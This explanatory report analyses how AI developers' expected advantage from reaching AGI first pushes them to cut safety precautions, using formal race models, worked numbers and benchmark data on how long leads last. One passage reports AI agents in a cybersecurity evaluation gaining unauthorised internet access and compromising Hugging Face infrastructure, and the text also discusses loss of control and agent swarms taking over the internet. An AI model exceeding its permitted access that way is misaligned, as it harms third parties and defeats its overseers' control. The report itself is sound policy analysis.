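# Safety precautions for AI developers who expect a large advantage from reaching AGI first

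## What does it mean to expect an advantage from reaching AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and other companies are competing to build more capable systems, and several of their leaders expect AGI soon. Some of these leaders, and some officials in Washington, also believe that whoever builds it first will gain an advantage that latecomers will not. This belief matters for safety because testing a model, guarding it against theft and holding it back for a month all take time or money, and a company that thinks it is in a race has a reason to cut back on these precautions.

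How close AGI looks depends partly on the definition. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, uses the term for systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it much more strictly, as a system that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" instead in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and pictures it as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. A company could meet the loosest of these definitions and still be well short of the strictest, so two people who talk about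 "getting there first" may mean different levels of capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only if the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about AI development. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow it down, including rules, and tries to slow its competitors. By this definition, the two authors did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. For most questions about precautions, a looser definition is enough, in which developers are racing when each gives something up to reach AGI before the others.

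The prize developers race for is the extra gain they expect from reaching AGI first rather than later. If a company would earn $100 billion by coming first and $80 billion by coming second, the prize is $20 billion. The lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American companies with the most capable models "are rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay is large. If a developer leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead.

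A precaution is any measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe, such as testing, security, safety research or simply waiting. Anthropic took one when it put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its work on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The safety cost is the time, computing power, model performance or money that a developer gives up to take a precaution. People in the field often call it the alignment tax. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors build their analysis on the same trade-off, since resources used to move faster cannot also be used to make the system safer.

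### Three things people hope to win

The most familiar kind of advantage is a commercial lead, which means having more customers, revenue and investment than rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei, in an earlier interview, had called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also argued that a leading company can do more than a follower to influence its rivals to adopt better safety practices, although he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that reasons this way can count its market position as a safety measure, and will be slower to give it up for a precaution.

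A research lead is different because it may compound. AI systems already help build their successors, so the developer with the best model may also have the best help building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, though volume of code is a loose measure of research progress. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

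Those statements are about speed. Anthropic claims more clearly in its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public, that this kind of speed decides who wins. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a commentator on AI, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. On this reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

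When AI speeds up research, a developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in time does not. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and AI assistance then makes A's research four times as fast. In the next three months, A makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. B gets the same acceleration when it reaches the same point, three months after A did. A may still be only three months ahead, but the difference between the two systems on any given day has grown from three months of progress at the old rate to a year.

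The largest advantage anyone expects is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to overpower or control all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". They explain the reasoning behind this expectation as follows. AGI would automate most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, and overwhelming superiority in both would lead to military superiority. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a country with 100 million virtual geniuses could put ten million on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research and so on. He wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval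 swordsmen.

Officials also use the language of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress to set up a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. They also quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But one can want to win without believing that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would give a country complete domination.

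Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen depends on a three-year gap between nations, but the American companies are a few months apart. On those numbers, an American company racing another is competing for customers, and the strategic argument applies to rivalry between countries. The exception is a research lead that grows. AI would have to speed up research twelvefold for a company to make three years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in three months. Someone who expects that will see a decisive advantage in a lead that others consider trivial, and will therefore fear even a six-week delay.

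### When the advantage does not arrive

An expected advantage can change behaviour even if it never materialises. For example, suppose two firms each have a new system ready, with three months of safety tests still to run. Each believes that the first to release will take the whole market, worth $10 billion a year. Each also suspects that the other will skip the tests, so both skip them. They release in the same week and split the market evenly, each receiving $5 billion a year.

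If both firms had run the tests, they would have released in the same week three months later and split the same market. Neither gained an advantage over its rival by skipping them. They got three months of earlier sales, but their products had whatever faults the tests would have caught. Learning afterwards that the market was big enough for both does not fix those faults.

Even a manager who thinks the market will be shared may skip safety tests if she suspects that her competitor thinks the winner will dominate it. The same reasoning could lead states to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of AGI, and the only condition they give is that nations believe AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage. A country might therefore attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that AGI would never have given it.

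Commercial expectations have already changed within a few months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published at the beginning of June, put Anthropic ahead in the AI race but cautioned that its lead "could be fleeting". In late October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. One quarter doesn't show how long leads last, but a developer has to decide how much testing to do without knowing how long its own lead will last.

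### How large, when, and for whom

Anyone designing a precaution for developers in this position has to decide how large it should be, when it should apply and who must follow it.

The size of a precaution is the hardest part for an outsider to get right. Lotz reports two measures that Anthropic set for itself in November 2026. One is a six-week delay, which Amodei said the company would extend if needed, so its length depends on how long the work takes. The other is a fixed 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier", before Anthropic uses that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period experimental. A fixed period is easier for an outsider to check, but 14 days may be far too short for one model and pointless for another.

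Safety measures can come too early or too late. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach developers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Early rules can also target the wrong risks. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, he wrote in his June essay that under any rigid list of safety requirements, items that turn out to matter very little would likely take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. He has a commercial interest in flexible rules, but the difficulty is real. Waiting is also dangerous, because Congress can take several years to act, and by his account AI could go from a toy to the country of geniuses in that time.

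Precautions also differ in which stage of development they cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gained internet access they should not have had and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing rather than in a consumer product, as Business Standard noted, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

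A precaution can apply to one company, every company in a country, or companies everywhere. Amodei's September plan has a step for each. Anthropic committed by itself to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and beyond that an understanding with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. A month later Amodei announced the six-week delay, which no rival had agreed to match. The delay is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion if a company with a lead of months can give up some weeks of it but can't accept an open-ended slowdown.

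A precaution can be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, or it can set a careful developer back so far that a less careful rival takes the lead and builds the dangerous system instead. Business Standard noted that a company that slows down voluntarily could lose ground if its rivals do not, and that Washington sees leadership in AI as strategically important in its competition with China. Amodei calls building too fast reckless, but he also says that not building at all could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

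Handing over the lead is a serious error only if the rival is less careful and being first matters. Developers are poor judges of whether a rival is less careful, since each tends to see itself as the responsible one. A common rule that binds competitors at the same time removes the problem, but only among the companies it covers.

### What could go wrong, and how likely it is

The main dangers to weigh against this advantage are loss of control and severe misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Severe misuse means that people use a capable system to cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event "catastrophic" only if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They count it as misuse if a group that controls AGI uses it to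 dominate the world, so they see the decisive strategic advantage that some racers hope to win as one of the catastrophes to prevent.

The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei argued that a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic, and he worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its S-1, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies that go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so one should not read too much into a risk section, but Mowshowitz thought the filing understated the danger.

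Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe vary widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who have worked at Anthropic also disagree. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from the company in September 2026, warned that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

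Some of this spread probably comes from people assuming different precautions. Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If he is right, an estimate means little unless we know what precautions its author assumes. Two researchers may agree about the technology but give estimates of 10% and 1% because the first expects companies to skip their tests and the second expects them to run every one.

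## How does the expected prize change how much safety a developer buys?

A developer that expects a large prize has more to lose by coming second, so it will take more risk to come first. How much more risk depends on how close its rivals are and on who would suffer from a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have studied both factors with small mathematical models of a race. The models leave out nearly everything that happens inside an AI company, but they show how the size of the expected prize affects decisions about safety.

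### The runner-up's temptation

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

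Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures the prize for coming first rather than second, as a fraction of the difference in value between success and disaster. A company that expects $100 billion for coming first, $80 billion for coming second and nothing after a disaster has an enmity of 0.2.

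Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.5. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30% chance of success and is worth nearly 0.3 to it. Losing is worth only 0.25, because the leader would succeed half the time and the runner-up values the leader's success at 0.5. The runner-up would therefore overtake, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up can win only by going below 0.2, which is worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets from losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

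The same comparison gives the general rule. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up gets almost *s* − lead by overtaking and *s* × (1 − enmity) by losing, so it does better by overtaking if *s* is larger than lead ÷ enmity. The highest safety level the leader can keep is therefore lead ÷ enmity, capped at 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can keep total safety as long as the enmity is no more than 0.2. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 60% if the enmity is 0.5 and 80% if it is 1.

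A developer's lead allows more safety when precautions take less time. In this model, a lead of 1 is the head start that a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If a full set of precautions takes ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months, which is close to the gap between the leading American companies. If the same precautions took four months, a two-month lead would be 0.5, and the leader could take all of them even at an enmity of 0.5.

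How much safety the leader can keep depends on how much enmity it believes the runner-up has. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and know this, but the reasoning also holds if the teams are wrong. Suppose each team's enmity is only 0.1, but both teams believe it is 0.5. If they knew the truth, the leader could take every precaution and the runner-up wouldn't try to overtake it. Because they don't, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

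Knowing more about capabilities can also make the teams less safe. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever it sees that the runner-up is close behind.

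Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but whether private or public knowledge is safer varies. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities fall between 0 and 1, private knowledge gives a 56% risk and public knowledge 42%. AI companies publish test results for their new models, so their race is closest to the version with public capabilities, although each also has unreleased models that its rivals can't see. Hiding results would not be a simple remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

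### More competitors

Increasing the number of teams from two to five, with the same enmity of 1 and capability range of 0 to 2, raises the risk from zero to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% if every team's capability is public. But when each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race slightly safer if capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. This is because only weak teams take risks when they have that information, and the winner out of five is less likely to be weak than the winner out of two.

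*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their budgets between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

One of the three economists had found the opposite in an earlier model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete for a prize through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently. A level is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing their own choice, and the most reckless player alone determines whether that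 is true. If AI development works this way, one company that overestimates the prize could set the level of risk for the whole industry.

The model of divided budgets looks closer to the choice AI companies face, since the same chips can train a stronger model or test an existing one. Still, the disagreement means a regulator can't assume that fewer companies are always safer. The effect of having fewer companies depends on whether danger comes from how each one divides its resources or from how much risk the most reckless one will accept.

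### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can keep racing when they would be better off if nobody reached AGI. Each firm can expect to gain from AGI on average unless the market is larger than a critical size, in which case each can expect to lose but still races.

An example shows how this can happen, using round numbers that are not the economists' own. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that gets it first and nothing to the others. The race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, whether or not it took part, so each firm's expected loss is 8. The prize survives 60% of the time, so its expected value is 60. In a race of five equal firms, each firm's expected share of the prize is 12, which leaves an expected net gain of 4. In a race of ten, the share falls to 6, which leaves an expected net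 loss of 2.

All ten firms would prefer that nobody raced. But if the other nine continue, a firm loses 8 by quitting and 2 by staying, so it stays. Dziuda gave the same explanation in an interview with the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. In the economists' model, the risk also grows as the industry splits into more firms, which the example leaves out.

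This helps to explain how a chief executive can warn the public about AI while building it. It also affects how to interpret company leaders' calls for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can want a rule for this reason even if it is not unusually public-spirited and would not follow the rule alone.

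Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical market size. With few firms, more computing power may let each do more safety work alongside its capability research. A government that restricted chips in such an industry could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

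The economists assume that firms see enormous value in being first, and their results hold whether or not the firms are right.

### When ruin drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026) argues that even the prospect of a very severe catastrophe need not stop developers from racing. The model uses real options theory, which is used to value waiting when an investment can be made now or later. Two players, which Tan mainly thinks of as the United States and China, each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

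Write *V* for the value of AGI, *I* for the cost of deploying it, *D* for the damage that ruin would do to each player, and *p* for the probability that the AGI is safe. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The two payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Coming second: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected damage from ruin, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys once *V* exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)p), a threshold that doesn't depend on *D*.

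Suppose that deploying costs 10, that AGI is safe half the time and that the second player gets nothing. Each player will then deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 20. If AGI is worth 50 and each player loses 100 if it is unsafe, the first to deploy can expect to lose 35 and the second can expect to lose 50. If each player would lose 1,000 instead of 100, the expected losses become 485 and 500, so going first is still better by 15.

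Deploying would be worthwhile in itself only if AGI were worth more than 120 when ruin means a loss of 100, or more than 1,020 when ruin means a loss of 1,000. Tan calls the range between the value that triggers deployment and the higher value that would justify it the "suicide region", in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value needed to justify deployment but doesn't change the value that triggers it.

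Ruin cancels out of the decision only if it is equally bad for both players and equally likely whichever deploys. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. If a player that waited were similarly safe, it would get 0 by waiting and lose 35 by deploying, so it would wait, and a larger *D* would make it wait longer. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys would also make the danger affect the decision.

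If the second player got a share of the gains instead of the winner taking everything, ruin would still cancel out, but players would be slower to deploy. With a 40% share, the threshold for deploying rises from 20 to 100, so a player with an AGI worth 50 would rather let the other go first. At an even split, neither player gains by being first. A developer that expects the winner to take everything is therefore in a much more dangerous position than one that expects a large share for second place, even if both fear catastrophe equally.

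Tan's comparison also assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, so it leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way, and contrasts this starting point with that of a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which begins before the race. In that model, both sides can hold back if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. So the size of the catastrophe may still matter to players who think restraint is possible.

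Developers rarely think that the risk is the same whoever deploys AGI. In Tan's model, a player who believes itself the safer one has an additional incentive to go first, equal to the loss from ruin, *D*, times the difference between the two players' probabilities of building safe AGI. Suppose it puts its own probability at 50% and its rival's at 40%. If *D* is 100, the additional incentive is 10, and if *D* is 1,000, it is 100. The worse such a player expects ruin to be, the more reason it has to hurry. By the same formula, a player who thinks its rival is safer has a reason to hold back, but few developers have said that a competitor is safer than they are.

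Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of very capable systems, as evidence that competition erodes safety. The decision fits the model, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI's managers having thought that catastrophe was unlikely.

### What a month of delay must be worth

Tan's players can't reduce the danger by waiting if their rival deploys anyway. In practice a developer's own speed adds to the danger, so slowing down should remove some of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much danger a delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. In the model, developers compete during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power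 to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5% and customers get the rest, so a developer can increase safety only by going more slowly.

Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn how to control later, stronger models, but it also exposes the world to dangerous models for longer. In Gan's main calculation, the first effect is larger. Gan adds up the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, over the whole takeoff. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay reduces this total. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a month worth 1% reduces the total by 0.01.

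Suppose first that a common rule makes three developers all slow down by a month. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, because all three are delayed equally. Their only loss is from receiving their gains a month later. Gan discounts future gains by 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, so slowing down is worthwhile for the group as long as the extra month is worth at least 0.25% of those gains.

A developer that slows down alone gives up the same 0.25% but removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. For that third to be worth 0.25%, the value of a month has to be at least 0.75%. The delay also makes the other two developers safer, but the developer that slows down doesn't count their benefit. The risk that a developer ignores because it falls on others is called the hazard externality.

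Competing for the prize makes a developer lose much more by waiting. In Gan's main case, a company that survives without winning keeps a value of 1, and the winner gets an additional 3. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or 2.5 over a full year. If three developers are level, each has a one in three chance of winning, and falling a month behind lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3, the developer loses 0.05, which is 2.5% of its company's average value of 2. Discounting adds 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%. Since waiting removes only a third of the hazard, a month has to be worth three times the total loss, or about 8.3%, to justify the wait.

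Gan calls the required value the hurdle and writes it as Nr + κ(N−1)π. *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. *Nr* is the 0.75% that a developer requires when there is no contest, and κ(N−1)π is the 7.5% that the contest adds.

The first months of delay remove the most hazard and later ones remove less. Developers with a high hurdle therefore stop slowing down early.

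| Situation | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, arriving early wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The racing developers all reach AGI at the same time, so each still has a one in three chance of the prize. They would have had the same chance under the common rule, with far less danger.

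A shared rule that left 0.06% of computing power for capability research would be close to a complete halt. Takeoff would finish only because computing power keeps growing and models help to improve their successors. If the developers agreed to delay by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. One developer slowing down alone would achieve much less than a shared rule.

In this model, a larger expected prize greatly raises the chance of catastrophe, up to a point. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the chance would fall from 75% to 49%. If it made up three quarters, developers would put all the computing power not reserved for safety into capability research, and the chance would rise to 81%. It can't go much higher, because developers would have no more computing power to move into capability research.

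Adding competitors has a similar effect. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two developers race and 81% when four or five do. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan's developers each keep their own computing power when others join, rather than dividing a fixed pool.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

According to Gan, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That would make the prize by far the most important cause of the danger, but the figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk are judgments from a worked example by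 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The effect attributed to the contest is therefore the part of the assumed speed that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. If developers also hurry because they fear a foreign rival or like being first, the calculation counts that as part of the commercial prize. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines how much of the hurdle the contest accounts for, and tests the result in other ways.

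The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If each developer first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, while the contest continues, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap, compared with 91% when the contest is removed first. The shares differ because the two causes multiply each other. If waiting removes only a third of the hazard, a developer needs three times as much reason to wait, so everything it might gain from speed, including the prize, counts three times as much. Averaging the two orders gives the contest 65% of the gap, which is a fairer figure than 91%.

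Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. There is then less danger for delay to remove, and the value of a month at racing speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. The contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The gap is also much smaller, since the risk is 25% under racing and about 4% under the common rule.

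If the risk is lower, a smaller prize can explain the same speed. At a 75% risk, Gan had to assume that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by 2.5. At 25%, the hurdle is lower, and working back from it shows that a multiplier of about 1.1 is enough. An outsider therefore can't tell from speed alone whether a company that uses half its computing power for capability research expects an enormous advantage from coming first, or expects a small one and thinks the danger is modest.

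In the model, when the risk is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make developers spend more than half their computing power on capability research, even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, and adds that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But a developer that put even that risk at 10% would still race if it were persuaded that coming first brings no advantage.

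## Does the first developer gain a lasting advantage, and does it matter if not?

No AI company has yet turned a lead into a lasting advantage. OpenAI came closest with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 tests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

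### How far ahead the leaders are

Companies tend to stay in front for longer than seven weeks, because they often overtake their own models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI took the top place from Google on 11 December 2025 and held it for almost six months with four models in a row, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June 2026.

But a company can lead for six months with a rival close behind the whole time. A developer deciding whether it has time for a precaution needs to know how long a rival would take to catch up. One can estimate this from Epoch AI's scores by taking a leading model and measuring the time until another company's model first reached the same score.

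| Leading model | First rival to reach its score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 103 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 56 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 84 days |

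These leads range from three weeks to three and a half months, in line with Amodei's estimate of a few months. A six-week delay would have erased half of OpenAI's lead with GPT-5.4 Pro and three quarters of its lead with GPT-5.2 Pro. It would have been longer than Google's entire lead.

The figures are rough. They use release dates, and a company may have a stronger model it hasn't released. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, although the margin of error for a leading model runs from about three points below its score to about eight above. For June 2026, one Epoch AI page has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, and another has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8.

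Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an October 2025 count. The average gap was 8 points, which they compare to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the gap looks about twice as long when measured by the time OpenAI took to make the same improvement.

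In November 2026 the leading companies were still close together. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra was three points behind Fable and Google's Neon was four behind. For comparison, in September Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Mowshowitz noted a "very large gap" between open and closed models, and no open model in Fable's class. The leaders may therefore be pulling further ahead of the followers, though not of each other. This could be because the best models help their owners build better ones, or because developers of open models have fewer chips.

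A technical lead doesn't guarantee a commercial one either. Anthropic's model topped Artificial Analysis's ranking in early September, but according to Mowshowitz, the company struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter.

### Why the next lead could last

Anthropic and Google caught up with GPT-4 after it had led for nearly a year. But people did almost all the work of building the models that came after GPT-4. If AI takes over that work, a research lead may compound.

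Whether this happens depends on whether new models speed up research faster than it gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast but takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The time between generations then shrinks by a fifth at every step. A developer with a three-month lead begins half a generation ahead of its rival. By the tenth generation, which takes less than a month to build, the same three-month lead puts it nearly three generations ahead.

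Now suppose each generation takes twice as much work as the last. Research still becomes 1.5 times as fast with each generation, but the wait for the next one grows by a third each time. The fourth generation takes 14 months, and a three-month lead is then worth only about a fifth of a generation. AI would be speeding up research in both cases, so evidence that AI helps researchers isn't enough to tell whether leads will compound. That also depends on how fast the problems are getting harder.

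Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons both for and against expecting the first developer's lead to last. More computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also get some of the leader's progress cheaply by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. But the lead might last if AI finds more efficient ways to train models on the chips a company already has. These gains need not shrink just because the returns to computing power do, and each could help to find the next.

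The top score on Epoch AI's index showed no acceleration up to June 2026. It rose by 7.6 points in the six months to December 2025 and by 7.4 points in the next six months. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index takes as much progress as a point lower down. The figures also end just before the summer in which, according to Amodei, progress became drastically faster.

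By November, Mowshowitz thought superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but he added that they might not. Companies have to choose their precautions despite this uncertainty among people who follow the field closely.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Even a growing lead may never become decisive. The argument that it will become decisive depends on three steps, and each could fail. AI has to give its owner a large lead in capability, the owner has to turn that lead into economic and military strength, and rivals have to be unable to respond in time.

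Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first step by picturing AI progress as a series of levels. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine one level at which the leader can overpower everyone below, even a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that no such level exists, and that a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Very advanced AI could then give a decisive advantage over a country with today's models, but not over one whose models are a few months behind the leader's.

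The second step takes time as well as intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who argued from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, the leader has to manufacture them, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also need a way to prevent retaliation, such as a new kind of weapon.

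Economic strength could be just as slow to follow from a lead in AI. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them. Hospitals, banks and armies have to test a new system, retrain their staff and change their procedures, and they are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. By this argument, a developer with a few months' lead will lose it long before most of the economy adopts its invention.

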